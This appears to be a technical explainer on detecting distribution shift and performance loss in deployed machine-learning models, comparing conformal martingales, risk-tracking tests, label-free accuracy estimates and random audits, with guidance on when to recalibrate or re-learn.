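A fair bet typically loses money even though its average return is zero. Under the bet 1.5 − p, one p-value of 0.1 and one of 0.9 multiply the capital by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. After a million normal observations, the Simple Jumper's median capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ in the simulations by Vovk and colleagues. (This is far below the smallest positive number that ordinary software can store, so engineers should update the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts ratios directly rather than divide stored capitals.)

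The monitor must recover this loss before it can raise an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. In one of their examples, when the change comes late, the delay is almost certain to be at least 9% of that period. Averaging over several betting functions doesn't solve the problem.

Volkhonskiy and colleagues prevent the loss by resetting the logarithm of the capital to zero whenever it becomes negative, which again gives a CUSUM. The capital then recovers faster, but Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm.

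Bhattacharyya and Ramdas keep the guarantee by starting a new bet at every observation, with starting capitals, or weights, that add up to at most 1. The bet that starts at the change carries no earlier losses. With suitable weights, the detection delay grows only logarithmically with the length of the quiet period before the change.

The next table compares the two approaches for a false-alarm probability of 1%. We assume that the single martingale loses capital at the Simple Jumper's typical rate before the change, and that log capital grows by 0.05 per observation afterwards. In the restarted version, the bet that starts at observation k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)).

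| Normal observations before the change | Delay, single martingale | Delay, restarted bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 171 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 884 | 461 |
| 100,000 | 8,013 | 553 |

Restarting detects early changes more slowly, because each new bet has a small weight, but it detects late changes much faster. In a simulation by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas with a mean shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting reduced the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

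Vovk and colleagues instead combine the plain capital, for early changes, with a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for late ones. With the Shiryaev–Roberts version and a threshold of one million, the mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the simulated runs had one within 320,000, so the average is a poor guide to any single run. An operator who has to plan retraining in advance may prefer the CUSUM version. Vovk and colleagues used simulation to set its threshold at 400,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm within a million normal observations below 1%.

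### WATCH: tolerating mild covariate shift

A standard conformal martingale does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the calibration scores to avoid alarms for mild covariate shifts. If young patients become twice as common, each young patient's calibration score counts twice as much. The weighted p-value is the weighted share of scores larger than the new one, plus a random share of the ties. If P(Y | X) hasn't changed and the weights are exactly right, the weighted p-values are uniform and Ville's inequality still applies.

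WATCH runs two martingales:

1. The input martingale uses only the distance from each input to its nearest neighbour, so it needs no labels.
2. The main martingale uses residuals, and at first it gives all old scores equal weight.
3. When the input martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and uses its output to estimate the weights.
4. If the main martingale still reaches its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

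The combination also suggests a cause.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Covariate shift that reweighting can correct |
| High | High | Covariate shift too severe to correct |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

In the heat example, the insulation campaign would belong in the last row. The diagnosis is less certain when both martingales are high, because covariate shift and concept drift may have occurred together, or the classifier may have estimated the weights badly.

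Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a medical spending survey in which they changed the mix of respondents after the 500th of 3,000 test points. The shift was harmless, since interval coverage stayed at or above 90%. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one didn't, and the weighted prediction intervals became narrower.

One experiment changed the brightness of some CIFAR-10 photographs and averaged the results over five runs. With the mildest change and more than half the images unaltered, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm at medium severity with 40% of the images unaltered, but it did at the highest severity with 30% unaltered.

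They also measured the delay after harmful concept drift on three datasets. For comparison, they used two methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that directly track how often outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals. The first two delay columns are for a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Sequential test of misses | Shiryaev–Roberts on weighted martingale | Change detector for misses |
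|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingales were more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee. Under the average-run-length guarantee, their advantage was smaller, and it disappeared on the bike data. Weighting made almost no difference to these delays, so its benefit is avoiding unnecessary alarms.

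Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, because the first four versions of the paper omitted an assumption they call bag sufficiency. It requires that, given the set of past observations, the next one does not depend on their order. Without this assumption, the weighted p-values can depend on one another even if each is uniform, and Ville's inequality may fail. The assumption holds for independent data with a covariate shift, the case WATCH is designed for, but it generally fails for hourly weather, where the next reading depends on the most recent one.

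### PITMonitor: detecting changes in calibration

PITMonitor, which Farran introduced in March 2026, applies restarted betting to PIT values, the predicted cumulative probabilities at the outcomes. It ranks each new PIT value among the earlier ones to get a p-value, then bets on the pattern of past p-values. The interval from 0 to 1 has B bins, each with an initial count of 1:

f(p) = B × (count in the bin of p) / (total count)

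With 100 bins and 900 past p-values, the total count is 1,000. If a bin's count is 20, a new p-value in that bin doubles the capital. The restarted bets need only one stored number M, which the monitor updates as

M = f(p) × (previous M + w)

where w is 1/(t(t + 1)) at observation t. PITMonitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α.

PITMonitor compares new PIT values with old ones, so a consistently over-confident model doesn't trigger an alarm. An improvement in calibration can trigger one, so engineers need to inspect the PIT histogram after an alarm. Farran also estimates when the change began by finding the point after which the p-values look least uniform.

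To compare PITMonitor with other detectors, Farran trained a neural network with Gaussian outputs on 10,000 samples of synthetic data. Each of 10,000 test streams had 2,500 normal samples followed by 2,500 shifted ones. Farran tested three kinds of shift: an abrupt change everywhere, a gradual change everywhere over 500 samples, and a local change that spread in three steps. PITMonitor used α = 0.05, and the other detectors used a software library's default settings.

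| Detector | False alarms | Detected: abrupt / gradual / local | Mean delay, samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2 / 96.2 / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1 / 99.1 / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8 / 90.0 / 22.0% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4% | 1 / 6 / 70 |

ADWIN was faster than PITMonitor in every case and raised fewer false alarms. Its mean delay was 27 samples for both abrupt and gradual changes, probably because the library by default checks for a change only every 32 samples. The first check after the change comes at sample 2,528.

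Each detector stopped at its first alarm, so a false alarm in the first half of a stream prevented it from detecting the shift in the second half. PITMonitor and ADWIN detected the shift in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm, so their detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100%. With those default settings, Page–Hinkley almost always raised an alarm too early, so its 0.4% detection rate doesn't show that it is insensitive. DDM did miss most local changes, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. DDM needs predictions marked as right or wrong, so Farran counted a residual as an error if its size exceeded the median in training, which gave an error rate of about 50% from the start.

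ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate applies only to 2,500 normal samples. If false alarms continued at that rate, half of all normal streams would have one within about 190,000 samples. That is more than 20 years of hourly heat forecasts, but a bank may process that many card payments in a day. PITMonitor had already raised false alarms on 3.8% of normal streams, and its guarantee limits the total to 5%, so at most about 1.2% could have a first false alarm later. Whether the guarantee is worth the longer delay depends on how many samples the model processes in its lifetime.

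PITMonitor located the start of the abrupt change to within 1.2 samples on average, and the start of the gradual change to within 6.8. Its average error for the local change was 1,839 samples, because it tends to find the strongest change rather than the first.

### Why evidence fades after a change

In PITMonitor, as in the wine experiment, the reference set gradually fills with shifted scores after a change. Suppose there are 1,000 normal scores, and every score after the change is higher than all of them. Counting the scores at least as large as the new one then gives p-values that are roughly uniform between 0 and an upper limit:

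upper limit = shifted scores so far / all scores so far

| Shifted scores so far | Upper limit of p | Largest possible log growth per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The evidence fades even while the shift persists, so a weaker shift, which starts with less evidence, may disappear from the p-values before the capital reaches the threshold. Farran adds that a long quiet period slows PITMonitor's bets, because its histogram of past p-values then takes longer to reflect the new pattern. Volkhonskiy and colleagues note that no conformal martingale can detect a shift that exists from the first observation, because all the scores then come from the same distribution.

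Comparing new scores with a fixed reference window prevents fading but weakens the guarantee. With 99 reference scores, a p-value of 0.10 or lower should occur in 10% of normal hours, but the true rate varies around 10% from one reference window to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the rate is 13%, a monitor that bets on this excess gains about 0.0046 in log capital per observation, and its capital reaches 100 after about 1,000 observations even without any shift.

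Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that Ville's bound requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, and they describe their plots with a fixed calibration set as illustrative. The same caution applies to WATCH, which stops adding scores to its calibration set once it begins to reweight. A much larger reference window reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### When normal scores are not exchangeable

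All these conformal guarantees assume that normal scores are exchangeable or satisfy the weighted equivalent. Forecast errors are often not exchangeable, partly because overlapping forecasts reuse labels. Han and colleagues isolated this cause in the October 2026 simulation described earlier.

The same team tested a conformal monitor on real data, using three pretrained forecasters and five public streams, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. An adapter corrected the forecasts as labels arrived, and the monitor used the adapter's own errors. With a nominal false-alarm probability of 5%, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs without injected faults. Ville's inequality didn't apply because the monitor used a sliding reference window and reset its capital after each alarm. The team then replayed saved scores through a standard martingale with no resets. It crossed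 its threshold in all 180 runs, compared with an expected 9 at most under exchangeability.

These alarms are mathematically valid. Electricity use follows daily and weekly patterns, so its forecast errors may not be exchangeable, and the martingale detects this. But the alarm doesn't show whether the model has become worse, which is what an engineer wants to know.

Adaptation can also cause false alarms. In a simulation with independent noise and no change in the data, the complete adaptive system triggered an alarm in 60 of 60 runs. The adapter was still estimating how noisy the outcomes were, so its scores rose slowly and looked like drift. Holding the noise estimate fixed reduced the number of runs with an alarm to between 1 and 3. A longer warm-up before monitoring reduced it to zero.

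Fixing the noise estimate didn't help on the real streams, where the monitor still raised alarms in all 45 runs. The problem also occurred without adaptation. The residuals of the frozen forecasters crossed the threshold in all 45 runs with a fixed scale and in 39 of 45 with a scale computed from recent errors.

False alarms can also damage the model if they trigger an automatic response. In Han and colleagues' system, an alarm partly reset the adapter. After a brief disturbance in the weather data, this reset made forecast errors grow out of control in some runs. Removing the reset prevented most of the damage.

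Several repairs exist, each with a cost:

- **Use forecasts that share no labels.** Monitoring only every 96th score reduced the number of fault-free runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11 in Han and colleagues' tests. The guarantee returns only if the remaining scores are exchangeable, which the team could prove for a correct, fixed scoring model with independent noise. The delay is also long. With hourly data, the 92 observations in the earlier example would take about a year.
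- **Assume that dependence ends after a known lag.** *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), which concerns finding when a change occurred, shows that exact guarantees are possible if observations more than m steps apart are independent. With longer-lasting dependence, they are generally only approximate. In practice, m is rarely known.
- **Shuffle scores in batches.** Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly ordered batches. Shuffling a week of heat forecasts removes the daily pattern within that week, but not the difference between January and July, and the monitor then has to wait for the week to end.
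- **Set the threshold from past data.** Engineers can replay several normal years through the monitor and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. This replaces the guarantee with an estimate, which is only reliable if future normal years resemble past ones.

Monitoring a frozen copy of the forecaster addresses a different problem, which is that the residuals lose evidence of a change when an adapter adjusts to it. After Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, a Shiryaev–Roberts-type detector on the frozen model's residuals raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change. It raised no alarms on the adapter's residuals. Two thousand steps after the change, the frozen model's errors were still 14 to 17 times their normal level. These errors are still dependent on one another, however, so the detector's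 average-run-length guarantee doesn't hold for them either.

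## Testing whether accuracy has fallen

A martingale alarm is evidence that the scores have changed, but the model may still be as accurate as before. To find out whether accuracy has fallen, engineers have to test the loss itself. How well they can do this depends on how many labels they have.

### Tracking risk with all the labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the risk since deployment with the risk in normal operation:

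1. Compute the average loss on held-out normal data and add a margin. This gives an upper bound U on the normal risk.
2. After each new label, compute the average loss since monitoring began and subtract a margin. This gives a lower bound L on the average risk since then.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

The lower bound L is time-uniform, so with a stated probability, say 97.5%, it stays below the true average risk at every time step. Engineers can therefore check it after every label. If the risk has not risen by more than ε, a false alarm can occur only if U is too low or L is at some point too high. If each has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

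The margin in U makes the test less sensitive. The simplest valid margin, for losses between 0 and 1, is

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With n = 1,000 held-out labels and δ = 2.5%, this margin is 4.3 percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, which reduced the margin to about 2.5 points in their simulation. With that smaller margin, a tolerance of 5 points behaves like one of about 7.5. Engineers can avoid this increase by setting an absolute limit, such as an accuracy of 80%, because they don't have to estimate the normal risk.

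The method needs a loss with a known maximum. Misclassification, the Brier score and interval misses all qualify, but negative log-likelihood doesn't. Squared error qualifies only if the outcomes are bounded. The heat company could track interval misses, or count every error above 10 MW as 10 MW.

In tests on altered images, many visible shifts did not consistently trigger an alarm. With a tolerance of 10 points, a small network for handwritten digits consistently triggered one only when the digits were moved within the image, not when they were blurred or had a zigzag line drawn over them. Moving a digit is arguably the mildest of these changes to a person. Another test added fog to photographs and tracked the coverage of 90% prediction sets with a tolerance of 5 points. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

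L is a bound on the average risk since monitoring began, so a long normal period delays the alarm. If the error rate rises by 10 points after 10,000 normal predictions and the tolerance is 5 points, the average exceeds the tolerance only after another 10,000 predictions, even ignoring the margins. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes an average run length, the number of predictions between false alarms, of at least 1/δ. An average run length of 20,000 requires δ = 0.00005 for each test.

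The same procedure works when labels arrive late or in batches, although the alarm is then late too. It also works when the data keep drifting, but Podkopaev and Ramdas assume independent observations, and hourly forecast errors usually aren't independent.

Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, allows for correlated errors. His method smooths the measured quality over time and raises an alarm when the smoothed value differs from a target by more than a tolerance plus a margin. The margin is proportional to the square root of the long-run variance:

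long-run variance = sum of the covariances between measurements k steps apart, over all positive and negative k

If measurements k hours apart have a correlation of 0.6ᵏ, the long-run variance is four times the ordinary variance, so the margin doubles. The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of many observations, and it assumes that quality changes smoothly. Heinrichs reports that the method also worked with abrupt changes. The method also raises an alarm for unexpected improvements, since these may deserve investigation too.

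### Why a conformal martingale can miss a harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two overlapping classes and a classifier that was optimal when 25% of the data belonged to class 1. They then changed this share and ran conformal test martingales, the betting method from the previous section, 50 times per scenario. We calculated the error rates in the table from their set-up. The error rate is 12.7% when the share stays at 25%.

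| Share of class 1 in the stream | Error rate | Martingales |
|---|---|---|
| 75% from the first observation | 26% throughout | No growth |
| 25% for 100 observations, then 75% | 13%, then 26% | A small fraction of runs detect the shift |
| 10%, rising slowly to 45% | 9% to 18% | Weak response |
| 50%, rising slowly to 85% | 19% to 29% | Weak response |
| 10%, rising in large steps to 90% | 9% to 30% | Consistent detection |

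The researchers class the slow rise to 45% as harmless and the slow rise to 85% as harmful, but the martingales behaved similarly in both. The error rate rises by about 9 points in each. A martingale compares a stream with its own past, so it doesn't reflect that one stream started well below the normal error rate and the other well above it.

The martingales are at a disadvantage in these scenarios because they have at most 100 normal observations for comparison. Engineers could first run the held-out normal data through the martingale, as Vovk and colleagues did when they began their wine stream with 1,000 white wines. This should improve detection, but engineers still couldn't tell from the size of the capital whether the loss had risen by more than the tolerance.

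### Prediction-powered monitoring with a few labels

If labels are expensive, engineers can ask another model to label the remaining inputs. Those labels contain errors, so Zhang and colleagues use a small set of true labels to correct them. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, dates from February 2026 and estimates the risk as

risk = η × A + B − η × C

- A is the deployed model's average loss against model-made labels, on the unlabelled inputs.
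- B is its average loss against true labels, on the labelled inputs.
- C is its average loss against model-made labels, on the same labelled inputs.

The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the model-made labels. Suppose η is 1 and the labelling model disagrees with the deployed classifier on 20% of the unlabelled inputs but 18% of the labelled ones. The labelled sample is probably slightly easier than average. If the classifier's true error rate on that sample is 22%, the corrected estimate is 20 + 22 − 18 = 24%.

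If the labelled inputs are a random sample of all inputs, A and C have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased even if the labelling model is poor. A good labelling model reduces the variance, which narrows the margin in the lower bound. The rest of the test is unchanged, including the limit on false alarms.

In the experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. The table shows when the average risk passed the limit and when each method raised an alarm.

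| Task | Limit passed | True labels only | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise, labels from a larger network | Step 600 | About 800 | About 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About 530 | About 500 |

The model-made labels shortened the delay by 20% for the photographs and 12% for the questions. Better labelling models shortened it more. On the question-answering task, the alarm came on average at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so the delays would be longer at a stricter limit.

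The team also used the deployed classifier's own top class as the label. The error rate would then always be zero, so they measured the squared error of the classifier's probabilities instead. On the photographs, this moved the alarm from about step 790 to about step 760.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the delay helps explain why the gains are modest. If accuracy has already fallen when the test begins and one true label arrives per step, their approximation for a test with true labels only becomes, at the best value of its tuning constant,

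labels needed ≈ ln(1/δ) / (d − v ln(1 + d/v))

where d is the distance between the new error rate and the alarm limit, and v is the variance of a single loss. With an error rate of 30%, a limit of 22% and δ = 5%, d is 0.08, v is 0.21 and the test needs about 245 labels.

Suppose the losses against true and model-made labels have the same variance and a correlation of 0.7. With 15 unlabelled inputs per label, the best η reduces the variance of the estimate by 46%. But the prediction-powered estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the method must allow for a wider range of values. With this wider range, the test needs about 213 labels, a reduction of only 13%.

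### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Without new labels, the simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that, for each predicted class, this estimate is correct if confidence is calibrated on current inputs. But engineers can check calibration only on older labelled data, and it may not hold after a shift, as in the Telegram experiment described earlier.

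Confidence-based performance estimation, or CBPE, uses the same assumption to estimate other metrics. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas for two classes. Let p be the calibrated probability of class 1, which the classifier predicts if p is at or above a threshold:

- Expected true positives: sum of p over inputs at or above the threshold
- Expected false positives: sum of 1 − p over the same inputs
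- Expected false negatives: sum of p over inputs below the threshold
- Expected true negatives: sum of 1 − p over the same inputs

For example, a bank's model assigns fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to five payments and flags those above 0.5. The expected counts are 1.6 true positives, 0.4 false positives, 0.4 false negatives and 2.6 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is 4.2/5 = 84%, and the model is expected to catch 1.6 of 2.0 frauds, or 80%. Solozobov warns that CBPE typically overestimates performance under concept drift.

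Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe two steps:

1. On labelled normal data, find the confidence threshold that as many predictions exceed as are correct. If accuracy is 85%, then 85% of predictions should lie above the threshold.
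2. On new data, use the share of predictions above that threshold as the estimate of accuracy.

If 74% of new predictions exceed the confidence threshold, the estimated accuracy is 74%. For this estimate to be right, the share of predictions below the threshold has to keep matching the error rate, but those predictions don't have to be the wrong ones. Negative predictive entropy can replace confidence as the score.

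Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and two other estimates. The difference of confidences starts from the accuracy on normal data and subtracts the drop in average confidence, which removes any constant over-confidence. The disagreement method trains a second network and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree. The table gives the average error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on normal data and with entropy as ATC's score.

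| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected or artistic images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, natural shift | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
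| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every comparison, but its average error was 11 to 18 points when familiar classes contained new subtypes, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal. An engineer who can tolerate an error of only 10 points couldn't rely on it in those cases.

Labelled examples of earlier shifts only partly solve this problem. Garg and colleagues used labelled shifts with familiar subtypes to fit a correction to the difference of confidences. On new subtypes, the correction reduced that method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but uncorrected ATC had an error of 10.2. The relation between confidence and accuracy therefore differed between the two kinds of shift.

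"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" analyses average thresholded confidence (ATC) on a simple classifier that uses one reliable feature and one misleading feature. ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the misleading feature's relation to the label changes, but overestimates it if the reliable feature's range shrinks.

### A second model that predicts errors

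*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input. This can be easier than predicting the outcome, for example if most errors come from a few recognisable groups.

The second model only has to separate large errors from small ones. On labelled normal data, the researchers choose one threshold for the true error and another for the predicted error, so that the second model flags as many large errors as possible while fewer than 20% of its flags are wrong. After deployment, they track the share of inputs it flags and use that share in place of the true risk in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

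Suppose that out of every 100 normal inputs, the second model flags 16 with large errors and 4 without. Later it flags 30 out of every 100. If at most 4 of those are wrong flags, at least 26 of every 100 inputs now have large errors. The method's key assumption is that wrong flags do not become a larger share of all inputs. If the 10 extra flagged inputs are unfamiliar ones that the deployed model handles well, the assumption fails and the alarm is false.

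The researchers recommend the more powerful of two versions of their test. In that version, the share of wrong flags on normal data cancels out of the comparison, so an alarm means only that the total share of flagged inputs has risen by more than the tolerance and margins. It tests for input shift, concentrating on inputs where the model used to make large errors.

Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in four tabular datasets by withholding groups from training and gradually adding them back. They counted any increase in error as harmful. Averaged across the datasets, their test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler test, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error models were poor, explaining at most about a quarter of the variance in the errors.

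Results on natural shifts were weaker. The team trained income classifiers on US census data from individual states in 2014, then applied them to other states and years. Their test detected only 48% of harmful shifts, while the simpler test detected 1%. Just 1.9% of their test's alarms were false, and the average alarm came about 430 observations after the change.

The deployed models in these experiments were random forests, but the team also tested a deep network that made many errors on photographs of blond men. When these photographs became more common, the test responded almost as it would have if it had used the true errors.

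### Following a gradual shift

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for monitoring performance when data shifts slowly. It models the change with optimal transport, which matches the points of one dataset to those of another while moving them as little as possible. Matching in many small steps can link today's inputs to the original labelled data even if a direct comparison would be unreliable.

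The method assumes that each step is small and that nearby inputs keep similar outcomes. A sudden jump breaks the first assumption, and small matching errors can add up over many steps. Koebler and colleagues therefore also estimate how uncertain the performance estimate is and request labels to make that estimate reliable again. They report that the method outperformed existing estimators under several gradual shifts and was better than other strategies at choosing which inputs to label.

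### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a company uses a frozen classifier to predict which customers will renew their contracts. In world A, nothing changes. In world B, a competitor cuts its prices, so customers with the same records make different choices.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy estimated by CBPE | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy estimated by ATC | 85% | 85% |
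| Inputs flagged by an error model | 20% | 20% |
| Actual accuracy | 85% | 70% |

No better label-free method could separate these worlds. As explained at the start, label-free signals keep the same distribution as long as the inputs do, so

P(alarm in world A) = P(alarm in world B)

A monitor with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in world A therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting the fall in world B, no matter how many inputs it receives.

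Even when the inputs change, they may not reveal whether accuracy has fallen. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its new accuracy can be determined from old labelled data and new inputs only if the data and any assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y | X) for the new data. One of their examples compares covariate shift with label shift, and the two-class simulation above can illustrate it numerically.

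Suppose the new inputs look exactly as they would if the share of class 1 had risen from 25% to 75%. Under label shift, the classifier's error rate rises from 12.7% to 26.0%. But the same inputs could come from a covariate shift, with P(Y | X) unchanged, and the error rate would then be only 18.0%. If we tolerate an increase of up to 10 points, only the label shift is harmful.

Average confidence would give an estimated error rate of 18.0% in both cases, because this classifier's probabilities follow the old P(Y | X). A method based on label shift could instead estimate the new class shares from the inputs and give 26.0%. Each estimate is correct if its method's assumption holds, but we can't tell from the inputs which assumption does.

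### What a random audit costs

A small random sample of true labels solves this problem because the labels differ between the two worlds. The company could call 10 randomly chosen customers a day and ask whether they plan to renew, if their answers are reliable enough to serve as labels. It could then use the risk test without assuming anything about the kind of shift.

The test can be slow to raise an alarm. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions a day and is normally 85% accurate. With a tolerance of 5 points and a 2-point margin for uncertainty in the normal error rate, the alarm limit is an error rate of 22%. With δ = 5%, the formula above gives a delay of about 245 labels if accuracy falls to 70%, and about 1,380 if it falls to 75%.

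| Predictions audited | Labels per day | Delay, fall to 70% | Delay, fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 2.5 days | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 10 | 25 days | 4.5 months |
| 0.1% | 1 | 8 months | 3.8 years |

If accuracy fell to 70%, the model would make about 3,700 additional errors before the alarm with a 1% audit, and about 370 with a 10% audit.

These delays are optimistic because the formula assumes that accuracy has already fallen when the test begins and that engineers have tuned the test to the size of the fall. A single planned test of 85% against 70% needs only about 42 labels by the earlier sample-size formula, but it has no tolerance and engineers can run it only once.

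The audit also has to sample predictions at random. If staff check only predictions with low confidence, the error rate they find doesn't apply to the rest. Customer complaints are also biased, because people are more likely to report some errors than others. Auditors may sample risky inputs more often if they record each input's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

Engineers also cannot rely on a label-free signal to decide when to start an audit. A rule that depends only on the inputs triggers labelling equally often in worlds A and B, so if it rarely does so in normal operation, it will rarely do so after the competitor's price cut. Engineers therefore have to keep labelling some inputs at random, even when every other signal looks normal.

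An audit helps only if someone can determine the true label early. A bank can pay an investigator to check a randomly chosen card payment for fraud within days, but it has to wait to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan.

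## Choosing between recalibration, abstention and re-learning

The right response to an alarm depends on which signals have changed and which haven't. Recalibration can't correct wrong predictions, and re-learning on faulty data makes a model worse. This table lists the patterns in the order engineers should check them.

| Pattern of signals | Likely cause | Response | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
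| An input disagrees with a reference instrument, or the change began with a software release | Broken sensor or pipeline | Stop updates, set the affected data aside, repair the fault | None; rests on argument |
| Inputs have shifted, but new labels show no harmful loss | Harmless shift | Keep the model | Some: needless updates worsened calibration in a simulation |
| Accuracy and ranking hold, but coverage or the signed gap has moved | Stated uncertainty no longer fits the errors | Recalibrate on recent labels | Yes, mostly from clinical models |
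| OOD or uncertainty scores are high on a minority of inputs | Unfamiliar or difficult cases | Abstain, or refer them to a person | Partial: stronger for uncertainty scores than for OOD scores |
| Residuals have grown, and recalibrated intervals are too wide to use | The learned relation is out of date | Re-learn on data from after the change | Yes, from simulations, a factory and text classifiers |

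The experiments behind the last column each test one or two responses. None of them tests the whole table as a decision rule.

### Ruling out a fault

Suppose the heat company's thermometer starts to read 2 °C too low, and the network forecasts 1.5 MW more for each degree of cold. The network's forecasts become 3 MW too high, which gives the same residual as the insulation campaign. A network re-learned on these readings would learn to compensate for the error, so its forecasts would be 3 MW too low once a technician repaired the thermometer.

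A second thermometer can separate the two causes, which the residuals can't do. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that automated laboratories run a similar check by measuring reference materials at regular intervals. After an alarm, the laboratory pauses, sets aside all observations since the last valid check, recalibrates the instrument and measures the references again before it resumes.

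A lasting change in how people measure an input needs a different response. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites research with nine real-world examples in which new measurement procedures caused miscalibration. If a hospital permanently adopts a new blood test, there is no fault to repair, and the new values are the right data for updating the model.

### Recalibrating when accuracy holds

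A classifier can choose the right classes with the wrong confidence. Temperature scaling can correct the confidence without changing the predicted class, because the largest logit stays the largest. Tomani and colleagues point out that some other methods, including isotonic regression, can change the predicted class.

Recalibration should use labels collected after the shift. In Tomani and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling fitted on undistorted validation images increased the average ECE under distortion for two of seven ImageNet networks. For MobileNetv2, the average ECE rose from 0.063 to 0.143.

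For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest correction adds one constant to every patient's log-odds. In the earlier sepsis example, where the true odds were 2.25 times the predicted odds, that constant is ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81. The patients' ranking by predicted risk stays the same, so AUC doesn't change.

### Calibration drift in clinical models

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. It quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes improved.

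*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulates changes in the event rate over time. When the rate rose or fell, a model without updates ranked patients about as well as the updated models, but its calibration intercept moved further from zero at each prediction time. When the rate stayed constant, the updated models were worse calibrated than the model without updates, probably because each update added noise from a limited sample and there was no drift to correct.

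Frequent recalibration also did well in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, which varied the updating method, the interval between updates and the amount of past data. Recalibration beat the other strategies and was the least sensitive to the interval and the amount of data.

Engineers still have to decide how much recent data to use. A short window follows changes quickly but contains few patients. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19, the researchers settled on the latest 2,000 patients. They compared several updates, from a new intercept to a complete refit with all candidate predictors.

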